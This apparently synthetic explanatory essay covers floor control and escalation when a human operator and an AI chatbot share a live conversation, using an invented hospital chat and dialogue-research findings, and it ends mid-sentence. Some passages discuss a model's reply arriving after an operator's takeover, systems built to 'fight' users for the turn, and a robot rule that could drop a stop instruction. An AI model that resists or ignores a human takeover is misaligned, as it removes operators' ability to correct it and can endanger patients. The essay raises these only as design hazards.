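# Who Controls a Live Conversation Shared by a Human Operator and an AI Model

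## What does it mean to hold the floor when a person and a model share a conversation?

Many companies, hospitals and public services answer messages with a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Many also have staff who can join a conversation the model is already handling. Either the model or a staff member can then respond to the customer or patient in the same chat window or on the same phone line, and somebody has to decide which one responds next. Vassilakopoulou and Pappas (2022), in *AI/Human Augmentation*, called this a new type of coordination problem between people and machines. They also noted that earlier research had looked mostly at how users deal with chatbots and seldom at how staff do.

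The running example is an invented hospital chat that extends a scenario from *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025), a white paper on dividing work between chatbots and staff. A patient who will have surgery the next morning asks the hospital's model when to arrive and when to stop eating, and the model answers both. She mentions in passing that she takes insulin in the evening, then asks whether she may drink black coffee at six. A nurse with several such chats open sees the word "insulin" and writes to her that he is taking over from the assistant and will ask the anaesthetist whether she should skip tonight's dose. One second later, the model's answer to the coffee question, "Yes, that's fine," appears below his message.

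The patient could easily read those words as permission to skip her insulin, although neither the nurse nor the model has written anything false. The problem is who could send a message and when.

The patient is the *user*, the person the conversation is meant to serve. The nurse is the *operator*, the person who can step in on the organisation's behalf. AI developers often use "operator" for the company that deploys a model, but here it always means the person. The third party is the model. The *floor* is the right to send the next message to the user or speak the next words. The nurse made a *takeover* when he claimed the floor on his own initiative. The coffee answer was an *in-flight reply* because the model began it before the takeover and the software delivered it afterwards.

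### How people take turns, and what a chat window removes

People who talk to each other rarely need anyone to assign the floor. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, used tape recordings to work out how people take turns. A speaker builds a turn from units such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word, and listeners can tell roughly where a unit will end. Each possible end is a "transition-relevance place", where the turn may pass to someone else according to rules that apply in a fixed order. If the current speaker has selected someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak. Otherwise anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may continue until the next possible end, where the same rules apply again. Two people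 sometimes talk at once, mostly at these places, but one of them soon stops.

People rely on prediction to take turns in conversation. *Turn-Taking in Human Communicative Interaction* (Holler et al., 2016) puts the usual gap between spoken turns at 100 to 300 milliseconds, but a speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to produce one word and about 1,500 for a simple sentence. Listeners must therefore be preparing their reply while the other person is still talking.

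In a chat window they have nothing to predict from. In *To Send or Not to Send*, Markman points out that chat reverses the order of speech, because a writer constructs a turn before claiming the floor by pressing "send". The server posts messages in the order they arrive, regardless of what each writer was responding to. Markman recorded the screens of six students planning a project by chat and captured an example, timed to the second. One student had asked the group whether they preferred Word or PowerPoint, and some time later she typed that both needed more information. As she finished, another student posted a question about the advantages of each program, and her remark landed directly below it, looking like an answer. Markman calls this a false adjacency pair, a term that also fits "Yes, that's fine".

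Markman's students let such accidents pass because the meanings happened to fit. In *Text Chat In Action*, O'Neill and Martin studied online business seminars with six to eleven people in the chat and found little confusion, even when several topics ran at once. Participants repaired misunderstandings in routine ways. Earlier work by Garcia and Jacobs, which O'Neill and Martin summarise, found that some writers guarded against misunderstandings by naming the person they were answering or repeating a few of that person's words.

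These results are reassuring about groups of people who know who is in the room. They apply less well to the hospital chat, because the patient may not realise that two senders are active and nothing in the model's three words ties them to coffee. The nurse can correct the impression if he notices it. The model can do so only if its software shows it the nurse's message and then lets it write again, which a takeover is supposed to prevent.

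Much of the difficulty of taking turns in text seems to come from delivering messages whole, rather than from text itself. In *Turn-Taking and the Local Management of Conversation*, Anderson, Beard and Walther (2010) analysed a three-person online conversation on a system that transmitted each keystroke immediately. The participants returned to many face-to-face habits, including ways of handling interruptions. This evidence comes from a single conversation, but it suggests that an operator who could watch the model's reply take shape and stop it would regain some of the control a listener has in speech.

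### Floor, initiative and responsibility

The word "floor" comes from the legislative chamber, where a member who rises to speak takes the floor. Researchers have since used it for something looser than a turn. In *Who's got the floor?*, Edelsky (1981) studied five committee meetings and found many stretches in which no single person held the floor. She distinguished floors that one speaker develops from floors that several people build together with overlapping talk. In *Who's Got the Floor in Computer-Mediated Conversation?*, Herring (2010) adds that posting a message online does not secure the floor, since others may ignore it. The evidence that someone had the floor is that later messages take up what they wrote.

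The narrower sense, the right to send, is more useful for a conversation shared with a model because software can enforce it. But Herring's point still applies. The nurse may have the sole right to send while the patient keeps addressing the assistant, perhaps because the patient has not noticed that anyone new has arrived.

*Initiative* is a different matter: it means steering what the conversation is about. Traum, in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, explains it through chess, where the players strictly alternate and yet one of them can be forced to spend every move reacting to the other. In dialogue, a speaker has the initiative when free to pursue their own aims with a turn, and lacks it when they can only respond. Someone who asks a question gives up the turn and keeps the lead. (How people and systems trade the lead in practice is a research field of its own.)

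Holding the floor also involves responsibility for the outcome. The sociologist Erving Goffman split the idea of a "speaker" into separate roles. According to the summary on EMCA Wiki, the animator utters the words, the author chose them, and the principal is the one whose views they express. *Participation* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 2004) illustrates the split with a press secretary who reads out a speech writer's text for a head of state, and describes the principal as the party socially responsible for what is said. If the model drafts a message and the nurse sends it, the model is the author, the nurse is the animator, and the hospital is a principal. Whether the nurse is also a principal depends on what his approval involved. If he only skimmed the draft for four seconds, there are weak grounds for holding him responsible for every word.

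Before the takeover, a different party held each of these three things. The model had the floor, since only its messages were going to the patient. The patient had the initiative because she chose the topics and the model followed. The nurse was responsible for spotting danger in the chats on his screen, although he had not sent any messages. His first message moved the floor to him, or should have, and the initiative went with it because the subject was now insulin. His responsibility also grew, since he had promised to find something out.

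The three can also diverge later on. Suppose the nurse keeps the floor but sends a series of model drafts almost unchanged. The patient sees a nurse's name on every message, and a record of who sent each one would show a human in control throughout, but the model's drafts determine what the patient is asked next.

Meincke and Terwiesch write that, as automation increases, primary responsibility for customer support shifts from operators to chatbots. This is reasonable if responsibility means doing the work, but not if it means bearing the consequences. In their own example, Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot promised a customer a discount.

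### The possible arrangements

An organisation can share out a conversation in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | Who can write to the user | What the other party does | In the surgery chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, operator watching | The model | The operator reads along, or checks the record later | The model answers while the nurse keeps several chats open |
| Suggestion mode | The operator | The model offers options or a finished draft | The model drafts the instructions; the nurse edits and sends them |
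| Operator alone | The operator | The model stays silent towards the user, though it may check the operator's work | The nurse answers; the model warns him that he forgot to mention driving |
| Both able to send | Either | Each can write at any moment | The coffee answer lands under the nurse's message |

The first three rows condense six configurations from Meincke and Terwiesch, who also distinguish between checks made during the conversation and checks made afterwards, and between a choice of options and a single draft. A model is on *standby* when it can read the conversation but has no right to reply.

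Meincke and Terwiesch's fifth configuration, in which an operator audits the chatbot in real time, covers two practices that treat the floor differently. The operator may approve each reply before it goes out, or may let replies go out and deal only with the exceptions. The accident with the coffee answer can happen under the second practice, but under the first it can happen only if the nurse approves the answer himself. Approving each reply takes time, and this configuration is appealing because one person can oversee several chatbots at once. They do not say how many.

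None of their six configurations describes a conversation in which operator and model both write freely to the user, although handling exceptions comes close. Few organisations would deliberately choose this arrangement, because it requires something like Edelsky's jointly built floor, and the user may not know how many participants are building it. But it can occur briefly during a live takeover, when the nurse has begun to write and the model has not yet stopped.

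Meincke and Terwiesch recommend keeping the operator in charge of the replies for high-risk tasks, using the model's suggestions for complex decisions, and letting the model answer when requests are numerous and simple. They argue for this advice but do not test it. It also assumes that one can classify a request when it arrives. The surgery chat began as a simple request about when to arrive and when to stop eating, but the right arrangement changed halfway through, when the patient mentioned insulin.

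A broader study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), points to the same gap. It classified 695 documented incidents in which people's dealings with AI agents went wrong, and found that most interfaces lacked a way to restrain the agent without shutting it down. The incidents extend beyond customer chat, but the nurse faces a similar problem. He might want to hold back one reply, or let the model handle the arrival times while he sorts out the insulin, but a single "take over" button doesn't let him do either.

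### Types of handover

A *handoff* is any transfer of the floor, in either direction. In *Job sharing between human professionals and chatbots*, Knott (2023) prefers the term "handover" for the moment when one worker passes a client to another, and argues that the mechanisms emerging in chatbots draw on those that human professionals already use with each other. Knott distinguishes types of handover for human and AI workers, and raises questions for engineers about when a handover should happen and how transparent it should be.

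It is useful to sort handoffs by who or what starts them. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) compares four cases of technical support and classifies each activity by what caused it to pass between person and machine: a fixed step in the workflow, an AI system's own uncertainty, or a supervisor's discretion. In a chat, the first two cause an *escalation*, and the third causes a takeover. Users can also start an escalation by asking for a person, though the paper's scheme leaves them out. A model escalates at a stopping point of its own, whereas a supervisor can take over in the middle of a reply, so unfinished replies are mainly a hazard of takeovers.

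Some requests for help involve no handoff. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in professional software, includes two ways for a human expert to take part. In one, the expert takes control to correct an error and then gives it back. In the other, the agent asks for a specific action and explains why, and the expert performs it before the agent continues. In the hospital example, the second approach would have the model ask the nurse the insulin question and pass on his answer, so the patient would deal only with the model. That avoids any collision, but it relies on the model to recognize that insulin is a problem, which it failed to do in the example.

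Handoffs also differ in what the user experiences. In *Human Handover*, the chatbot company BOTfriends calls a handover warm when a member of staff answers promptly in the same channel, and cold when it breaks the flow of the conversation or moves it elsewhere, for example from Facebook Messenger to email. Users will usually prefer a warm handover, which puts messages from both the chatbot and the staff member in one window.

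In a *hand-back*, the operator decides to return the floor to the model. *Resumption* is the broader term for any case in which the model speaks again after a takeover or escalation, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Where control can fail

In the hospital chat, the model first failed before the nurse typed anything, when it read the word "insulin" and went on to the coffee. Only luck and an attentive nurse made up for this. Meincke and Terwiesch suggest either giving the chatbot an explicit way to call for help or having a second chatbot monitor the conversation and alert the operator. Both proposals rely on a program to decide when to escalate, which requires it to recognise what it, or the chatbot it monitors, cannot handle.

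The transfer of control is another weak point. Messaging platforms can record which system owns a conversation (*thread control*), but changing that record does not by itself recall a reply that is already on its way. The user can then receive both the model's reply and the operator's, even though the operator sees that he has taken over.

In the first minutes after taking the floor, the operator may know less about the conversation than anyone else in it. A nurse who opens the chat at its last message, for example, would see only a question about coffee. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reviewed how three commercial products, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce, pass a case to a person. They supply the conversation history or a summary of it, which helps with continuity, but the study found no evidence that the person receiving the case had understood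 it.

Handing the floor back to the model can go wrong even when the operator intends it. In *ProSoftArena*, the agent continues from the state in which the expert left the software, so it can find the expert's corrections. A conversation gives the model less information. If the nurse telephones the anaesthetist and then telephones the patient with the answer, the chat contains neither call, and a model that takes the floor again with only the written record cannot know what they agreed about the insulin. The model may also take the floor without any hand-back, because the patient writes another question after the nurse has gone off shift.

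## What has dialogue research found about sharing the lead?

When the nurse took over the hospital chat, he gained the lead as well as the right to write to the patient. Software can record who may write, but the lead is harder to track because people pass it back and forth without announcing it. Since the late 1980s, computational linguists have tried to identify who has the lead at each moment, mostly to build systems that can share it. They call a conversation "mixed-initiative" when each side leads at times.

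### Reading the lead from the type of utterance

Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, used rules that Whittaker and Phil Stenton had proposed two years earlier. The rules sort utterances into four types and assign "control", the paper's word for the lead, to one of two people.

| Type | What it does | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | States a fact, or answers yes or no | The speaker, unless it answers a question |
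| Command | Tries to get the other person to act, even indirectly | The speaker |
| Question | Tries to get information | The speaker, unless it responds to a question or command |
| Prompt | Adds no content ("okay", "uh-huh") | The hearer |

Suppose the nurse asks the patient how much insulin she takes. His question gives him control. She writes "twelve units", an assertion, but he keeps control because she is answering his question. He writes "okay", a prompt, which passes control to her. She adds that she feels a little dizzy, and she keeps control because nobody had asked for this assertion. He tells her to check her blood sugar now, and the command gives control back to him. She asks whether her finger meter will do, but he keeps control because her question responds to his command. Control changed hands twice in six messages. The nurse had the floor throughout, since the model wrote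 nothing.

Walker and Whittaker would call the nurse's "okay" an abdication, meaning that it gives up control. People also give up control by repeating or summarising what they have already said. The command about blood sugar was an interruption, a term Walker and Whittaker use whenever the person without control seizes it, even if that person waits for the other to finish.

They applied the rules to 1,862 turns from a radio programme on personal finance, calls to a software support centre, and sessions in which an expert told an apprentice how to assemble a water pump. The expert controlled 60% of the turns on the radio and 51% in the support calls, but 91% in the pump sessions. Advisers needed facts that only the caller had, while both people in a pump session assumed that the expert knew everything necessary. Apprentices still made 73% of the interruptions in those sessions, often because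 a part would not fit and the expert could not see it.

Walker and Whittaker explain interruptions with the rule that listeners should interrupt if they know a relevant fact that the speaker lacks or has wrong. The nurse's takeover fits this rule well. But they also infer that a listener who does not interrupt has no disagreement, and that inference fails for an operator watching several chats. If the nurse had stayed silent, it might have been because he was reading another chat.

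Interruptions also tend to stay on the subject. In the radio dialogues, 7 of 34 third-person pronouns after an interruption referred to something mentioned before it, compared with 1 of 106 after an abdication. When an operator takes over, the patient's next "it" may refer to something the model wrote, so the operator needs to have read the preceding messages.

The rules also assume that it is clear which utterance answers which. The patient had asked about coffee, so the model's "Yes, that's fine" left the lead with the patient. Anyone who applied the rules to the utterances in the order they appeared on her screen would miss this.

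### Whoever opened the subject

Peter Heeman and his colleagues objected that these rules follow the lead too closely. In *Reconciling Initiative and Discourse Structure*, Strayer and Heeman divided three conversations about rail shipments into 91 segments, each with its own purpose. The person who opened a segment kept the lead throughout in 85% of cases. Sometimes the other person made a contribution that counted as leading, and in 17 of those cases the segment continued long enough to show who led next. The lead returned to the opener in 14 of the 17, although under Walker and Whittaker's approach it should have stayed with the other person.

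Strayer and Heeman concluded that a system only needs to track who opened the current segment. *Towards understanding mixed-initiative in task-oriented dialogues* (Yang, Heeman and Hollingshead, 2004) developed this into a two-level theory in which either person may show initiative within a segment, but the person who opened it has control.

The two views differ on who led the exchange about the patient's dizziness. Under Walker and Whittaker's rules, the nurse took the lead when he told the patient to check her blood sugar. On Heeman's view, the patient had opened that subject, so the nurse was contributing to it and the lead would return to her. Heeman's view seems right for small contributions, such as supplying a missing word, but less so when a nurse has just heard a possible warning sign. The evidence is thin, since one person coded both the segments and the lead in all three conversations.

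Traum applied his view of initiative in TRAINS-93, a planning system he worked on. The system put its obligations to the user, such as answering a question, before its own goals, so it gave up the lead whenever the user tried to take it. If it was unclear whose turn came next, the turn went to whoever had the lead. Putting obligations first makes an assistant polite in a two-party conversation, but in the hospital chat it would justify the misplaced answer, because the patient had asked about coffee and the model was obliged to reply. A takeover has to cancel that obligation or pass it to the nurse.

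### What users do when a system gives up the lead

Smith and Gordon, in *Effects of Variable Initiative on Linguistic Behavior in Human-Computer Spoken Natural Language*, studied a program with four levels of initiative that talked people through repairing an electronic circuit. For example, when a user reports that a light is off and the program has determined that the switch must be up, in directive mode it ignores the remark and tells the user to put the switch up. In suggestive mode it asks where the switch is set. In declarative mode it states that the light is on when the switch is up, and leaves the user to act. In passive mode it only acknowledges the remark.

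The experiment compared directive with declarative mode and kept the level fixed within each session. Eight students used both modes in separate sessions, and four of them started with directive mode. They attempted 141 dialogues and completed 118.

| Measure | Directive | Declarative |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 8.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| User utterances per dialogue | 27.6 | 10.7 |
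| Segments that the user opened | 9% | 37% |
| Utterances under the computer's control | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| Known misunderstandings that users tried to correct | 24% | 52% |
| Dialogues completed | 88% | 80% |

Users took the lead when the program offered it and skipped steps they already knew. The dialogues were much shorter but failed more often. Users' freer remarks were longer, and the program misunderstood more of them, so the experimenter stepped in about once every six user utterances, compared with once every eighteen in directive mode.

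The difference in corrections matters most for a shared conversation. In directive mode, users seldom tried to correct serious misunderstandings, even though an experimenter told them about these, because the program kept to its own plan whatever they said. Traum criticised the same mode because its replies often had little to do with what the user had just asked. If a model leads a patient through a fixed checklist, the patient may likewise stop volunteering information, including a remark that would have alerted a nurse.

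The timings are out of date, since the program recognized 125 words, took about eight seconds to respond, and required users to mark the start and end of each utterance with a code word. The effect on corrections may be less dated, because it depended on the program ignoring users as well as mishearing them.

Smith and Gordon also suggested that a system could treat frequent changes of lead as a sign that its user had gained experience and could take more control, but they did not test this. In a hospital chat, such changes might instead mean that the patient is confused.

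### When two people start at once

When two people try to lead at the same moment, they usually resolve the conflict in less than half a second. Yang and Heeman (2007), in *Avoiding and Resolving Initiative Conflicts in Dialogue*, examined such conflicts in two collections of recorded speech. In the Trains collection, one person has a shipping goal and the other, who plays the "system", knows how long everything takes. In the MTD collection, two players who can't see each other assemble a poker hand together, while a computer occasionally makes one of them start a short timed game.

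Yang and Heeman found 28 clashes in 45 minutes of conversation from the Trains corpus and 103 in 90 minutes from the MTD corpus. Most were accidents, since the second speaker started within 300 milliseconds of the first in 88% of the Trains clashes and 75% of the MTD clashes they analysed, too soon for most people to react. Deliberate interruptions were more closely linked to urgency. Players began the short game with a clash 24% of the time when they had 10 seconds to finish it, compared with 9% when they had 40.

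The overlap lasted 328 milliseconds on average in Trains and 427 in MTD, about one or two syllables. The person who spoke louder, relative to their own normal volume, won about 79% of the time. When an overlap lasted more than 600 milliseconds, the winner typically raised their voice in the second half while the other person did not.

Opening a segment gave no clear advantage. In segments that the Trains user opened, the user won seven clashes and the person playing the system won eight. This is some evidence against the view that control belongs to the opener, although the numbers are small. Knowledge may have mattered more, since the person playing the system had the information about the task and won 16 of 23 clashes overall.

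These findings apply better to phone calls than to text chat. Both speakers in the recordings could hear the overlap and adjust within a syllable. In a chat, the nurse and the model each send a whole message, and neither can hear urgency in the other's volume. Yang and Heeman also hoped to build systems that could win the turn, and wrote that a computer might sometimes need to "fight with the human user over the turn". That could be useful if a caller talks over a safety warning, but a model that spoke louder to keep the turn from the nurse would defeat the purpose of a takeover.

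### Drawing people out, or asking them questions

A system can also encourage users to lead. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, tested several ways to do this with a bot that chatted with owners of Amazon Alexa devices for entertainment. They measured initiative by the length of users' replies, the number of noun phrases in them and how unpredictable they were.

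Statements drew longer replies than questions, averaging 4.36 words against 3.55. Among bare statements, personal opinions did better than general remarks. Removing all questions from the parts of the bot that allowed it lengthened replies from 3.77 words to 4.01. The bot also tried back-channelling, which means saying something like "I see" to encourage the other person to go on. This worked best on a third of turns, where it raised the average reply from 4.11 words to 4.39. When the bot did it every turn, some users back-channelled in return or repeated themselves.

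These gains were less than one word and did not always mean that the user was leading. Annotators compared about fifty replies to bare statements with fifty replies from turns without that strategy. Replies showing medium or high initiative rose by 14, but so did replies showing none. Without a question to answer, many people said nothing the bot could build on. User ratings also fell slightly as the bot asked fewer questions, perhaps because its designers had not prepared it for users who led.

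Professionals who help people find information seem to do the reverse. Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2021), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search*, compared more than 150,000 transcripts from 16 collections, including 560 chats in which librarians answered real enquiries in 2010. For each chat they measured how much the assistant and the information seeker wrote, how many questions and requests each made, who introduced the recurring words, and who repeated words the other had introduced. On each measure, they divided the difference between the assistant's and the seeker's scores by their sum, so +1 means the assistant did all of it, −1 means the seeker did, and 0 is an even split.

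The librarians led by questioning people closely. They scored 0.30 for questions and requests, which in a single chat would mean making 65 out of every 100. Volunteers who searched the web on someone else's behalf in a laboratory scored −0.42, so they left most of the asking to the seeker. The librarians also wrote more than the enquirers (0.37) and repeated the enquirers' words more often than the enquirers repeated theirs (0.58). The two sides introduced the recurring words about equally (0.00), so both helped to define the subject.

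Vakulenko and colleagues conclude that designers should model search systems on professionals instead of volunteers. Training probably explains some of the gap, but the librarians were also helping people with real needs, while the volunteers worked on invented ones, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. Still, the hospital chat resembles a library enquiry more than small talk. When the patient mentioned insulin, a question about tonight's dose would have been a better response than "I see".

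### Language models that negotiate

Language models can ask such questions, but according to a 2025 robotics paper, *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, the dominant design largely avoids mixed initiative, with people asking and the model responding. The paper lists exceptions, including systems that help write documents, ask about ambiguous requests or persuade people to give to charity.

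The paper's system, MICoBot, is a household robot that discusses with a person which of them should do each step of a task, such as opening a package or packing a gift box. It estimates how long a step would take the robot, allowing for failure, and how long it would take the person. It then multiplies the person's time by a factor that reflects the greater value of that time, and divides by the estimated probability that the person will agree to help. If the factor is 2 and the probability is one half, a step that would take the person ten seconds counts as 40 seconds. The robot asks for help when this adjusted time is shorter than its estimate for doing the step alone. This calculation is related to Eric Horvitz's expected-utility rule for software assistants.

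Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot directed by a language model alone. MICoBot completed 78% of its tasks, and the other robot completed 28%. The lead switched between person and robot 2.4 times per trial with MICoBot and 1.1 times with the other robot, which seldom asked for help and accepted requests it could not carry out. By negotiating, MICoBot raised people's acceptance of its requests from 55% to 86%.

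Sharing the lead does not explain the whole difference, because MICoBot also had estimates of what the robot could physically do and the plain model did not. In a simulation, which gives a cleaner comparison, MICoBot did slightly worse when only the robot could start a discussion and much worse when only the simulated person could, because the robot then could not ask for help. A model that can never start an escalation would have the same weakness.

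But MICoBot treats a person's instructions as open to negotiation. If it finds no workable plan that satisfies all of them, it drops the most recent one first and explains why. This is sensible when someone asks a robot to do something it cannot do. In a takeover, however, the most recent instruction tells the model to stop, so the same rule could drop that instruction first.

### Three parties, one of whom can remove another

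Almost all of this research concerns conversations between two parties, but some of it should carry over to a conversation between a user, an operator and a model. For example, users correct a system more when it lets them lead. Someone who interrupts usually continues the current subject, so they need to know what it is.

The rules for passing the lead apply less well to a conversation with three participants. A prompt such as "okay" gives control to "the hearer", but when the nurse writes it, both the patient and a model on standby can read it. The nurse means that the patient should go on. Software that treats the word as a cue for the next speaker could let the model resume instead.

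In ordinary conversation, people also treat many interruptions as temporary. Walker and Whittaker describe people who break in with a question, get their answer and immediately let the other person continue, and Strayer and Heeman found that the lead usually returned to the person who had opened the segment. If the model had opened a segment by offering to take the patient through her preparations for surgery, it would be following the same pattern if it resumed once the nurse had dealt with the insulin. The model should not assume that the nurse wants it to resume, though he may.

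Walker and Whittaker observe that either person can seize control at any time, so whoever has it must have it because the other allows it. Unlike their speakers, who could not remove each other from the conversation, the nurse can remove the model, and he should not have to win the lead from it first. Separate research examines whether models choose to stay silent in a group, but their software can also stop them from sending messages. To do that, the software has to treat the nurse's first message as both a remark to the patient about insulin and a change in who may write.

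## When should the model call in a person?

The nurse in the hospital chat stepped in because he happened to see the word "insulin". If he had been reading another chat, the patient's safety would have depended on the model calling in a person. Escalating too rarely leaves people with wrong answers, but escalating too often gives staff work the model could have done and keeps other users waiting. An organisation therefore needs signs that a conversation is going wrong, and a way to decide how strong a sign has to be before the model escalates.

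### Five triggers and how they err

The table uses the surgery patient to show how five common triggers can go wrong.

| Trigger | How it misses trouble or comes late | How it fires needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a person | She does not know that anything is wrong | She asks at once, before trying a question the model could answer |
| The model has low confidence | The model is sure of a wrong answer | Odd spelling lowers its confidence in a correct answer |
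| The model fails repeatedly | The first failure does the harm | She repeats a question only to make sure |
| The user is angry | She stays polite, or leaves without complaint | She is angry about the car park |
| The user raises a forbidden topic | She writes "my evening jab" instead of "insulin" | She asks whether the ward has a fridge for her insulin |

A model's confidence in its next reply is different from the chance that the whole conversation will end well. A low-confidence trigger can therefore miss cases that need a person, although it looks like the most general of these triggers. The model may have assigned a very high probability to its answer that black coffee was allowed at six, and that answer may have been right. It still failed the patient, because it had passed over a remark that signaled the danger.

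A forbidden topic is one that the organisation does not let the model handle. A rule against such topics is easy to check, and the word "insulin" would have triggered it, but somebody has to think of each topic beforehand. Some topics, such as suicide, need their own procedures. A user's request for a person deserves weight whatever the law requires, because users often know things about their situation that they have not typed.

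### Weighing a failure against an operator's time

Comparing the average cost of carrying on with the average cost of escalating gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails if it carries on, *F* the cost of a failure, *H* the cost of an operator's time, and *r* the chance that the operator fails too. Carrying on costs *pF* on average. Escalating costs *H* every time, plus *rF* for the cases that the operator gets wrong. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

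*pF* > *H* + *rF*

and dividing both sides by *F* gives

*p* > *H*/*F* + *r*.

Suppose an operator costs 6, a failure costs 40 and operators fail one time in ten. The threshold is then 6/40 + 0.1 = 0.25, so the model should call in a person once its own chance of failing exceeds one in four. If staff are busy and waiting for one costs the user another 4, the threshold rises to 10/40 + 0.1 = 0.35. The model should then keep some conversations that it would have passed on at a quieter time.

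If a failure costs 10,000, the threshold falls to 10/10,000 + 0.1, or about 0.10. The costs of staff and waiting now hardly matter, so the model should escalate whenever it is more likely to fail than the operator. The operator's chance of failing, *r*, therefore has to be accurate for the conversation at hand. A nurse who can telephone the anaesthetist might get an insulin question wrong only once in a hundred times, which would lower the threshold to about 0.01. The calculation also assumes that waiting is only annoying. If the patient is about to inject herself, waiting can cause the failure, and the cost of waiting then grows with *F*.

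The right threshold for calling in a person changes during the day as queues lengthen and shorten. *Optimizing Automated Call Routing by Integrating Spoken Dialog Models with Queuing Models* (Paek and Horvitz, 2004) combines a model of the dialogue with a model of the queue to route calls.

Horvitz sets out the general approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut read each message and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes, based on whether the assistant acts and whether the user wanted the action. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines when plotted against the probability. The assistant should act when the probability is above the point where the lines cross.

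The escalation rule is a special case in which "acting" means escalating, and the action is "wanted" when the model would otherwise fail. A needless escalation wastes *H* + *rF*, while a needed one saves *F* − *H* − *rF*. The threshold probability of failure is the waste divided by the sum of the waste and the saving. That sum is *F*, so the threshold is again *H*/*F* + *r*.

LookOut could also ask the user what they wanted, which gave it two thresholds. It did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middling ones and acted at high ones. Asking can be very useful in a chat too. Suppose, with the first set of invented numbers, that asking the patient about tonight's dose carries a loss of 1 and always reveals whether she needs a nurse. The expected loss is then 1 + 10*p* for asking, 40*p* for carrying on and 10 for escalating at once, so asking has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between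 about 0.03 and 0.9. Real answers are less conclusive, so the true range would be narrower, but a model that can only carry on or escalate will often do one of them when it should have asked.

Horvitz also let users set the thresholds directly, and noted that any setting implies a judgement about costs. If an operator costs 6 and fails one time in ten, a manager who tells the model to escalate above a 40% chance of failure has implicitly set the cost of a failure at 20, perhaps without considering whether that figure is right.

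### Predicting trouble in AT&T's phone calls

The rule needs an estimate of *p* early enough to be useful. Researchers at AT&T tried to produce one about 25 years ago with How May I Help You?, an automated system that answered live customer calls. It sorted requests into 14 tasks that it could handle, such as placing a call or giving credit for a wrong number, and another category for requests that it had to transfer. An operator monitored every call and could take over if they noticed a problem.

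In *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System*, Walker, Langkilde and colleagues studied 4,774 of these calls. They labelled a call problematic if the caller hung up, the operator took over, or the system carried out the wrong task, and 36% of the calls met this definition. They acknowledged that the labels are rough, because a caller might hang up when a child starts crying and some operators took over sooner than others.

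A learning program then looked for if-then rules in the system's automatic logs. One rule predicted trouble if the system's confidence in its best guess at the task was not much higher than in its next best, and the caller had spoken for about seven seconds or more. In a follow-up, *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (2011), Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues repeated the exercise on 4,692 calls.

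| What the predictor had heard | Accuracy, original study | Accuracy, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always guesses success) | 64.0% | 67.1% |
| One exchange | 72.3% | 70.1% |
| Two exchanges | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| The whole call | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The diagnosis in the last row comes too late to help the caller. Most calls lasted longer than two exchanges, so a diagnosis made after the second usually left time to act. The follow-up raised accuracy after two exchanges to 80.3% by adding an estimate of whether the system had understood each utterance.

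Despite an accuracy of 80%, the rules missed many problematic calls. In the original study, a version that used two exchanges caught only 54% of them, although 78% of its warnings were correct. Walker and colleagues thought that prediction at this level might allow the system to run without human oversight. By their figures, about one call in six would then have gone wrong without a warning.

The follow-up shows that the predictor was most likely to miss calls in which the system did the wrong task. After two exchanges, it classified 69% of these as successful, compared with 41% of the calls that an operator took over and 36% of those in which the customer later hung up. In one wrong-task call, the customer wanted to know how much was owing on a bill. The system took this as a request to charge a call to another number, collected the details and thanked the caller. Its own records contained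 no sign of failure, so a low-confidence trigger could not have caught the mistake.

Walker and colleagues caught more of these calls by training a predictor on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls. The predictor missed only 21% of the wrong-task calls, but it raised false alarms on 39% of the successful ones, up from 6%.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the costs, which an accuracy figure doesn't include. The next table applies the invented costs from above, without a queue, to the 867 calls used to test the follow-up's main predictor. The predictor flagged 176 of these calls and missed 143 of the 285 that were problematic.

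| Policy | Total cost if a failure costs 40 | Total cost if a failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never transfer | 11,400 | 2.85 million |
| Transfer the flagged calls | 7,480 | 1.61 million |
| Transfer every call | 8,670 | 0.87 million |

At the lower cost of failure, using the predictor beats transferring every caller to a person by only 14%. At the higher cost, an organisation that relied on the predictor would lose almost twice as much as one that transferred everyone. The comparison assumes that operators fail equally often on easy and hard calls. Even so, it suggests that a predictor good enough for telephone billing could be much too weak for a hospital.

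### Finding the moment in a shopping chat

The AT&T predictor judged a call as a whole. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) instead tried to identify the messages at which a chat needs a person. They collected 7,500 customer-service chats from the Chinese shopping site Taobao in which a chatbot had answered without human help. Of these, 3,500 were about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. The chats averaged about ten messages each.

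Five experts labelled every message "normal" or "transferable". A message was transferable if the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed a negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself. A second expert checked at least half of the chats, and agreement was high (a kappa of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect).

The experts marked only 19% of the messages, but 93% of the chats contained at least one marked message. The data can show whether a program finds the right moment in a chat that is going badly. But only 529 chats needed no transfer, so the data are little help in estimating how often the program would interrupt a chat that is going well.

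The program, called DAMI, processes each message in three steps:

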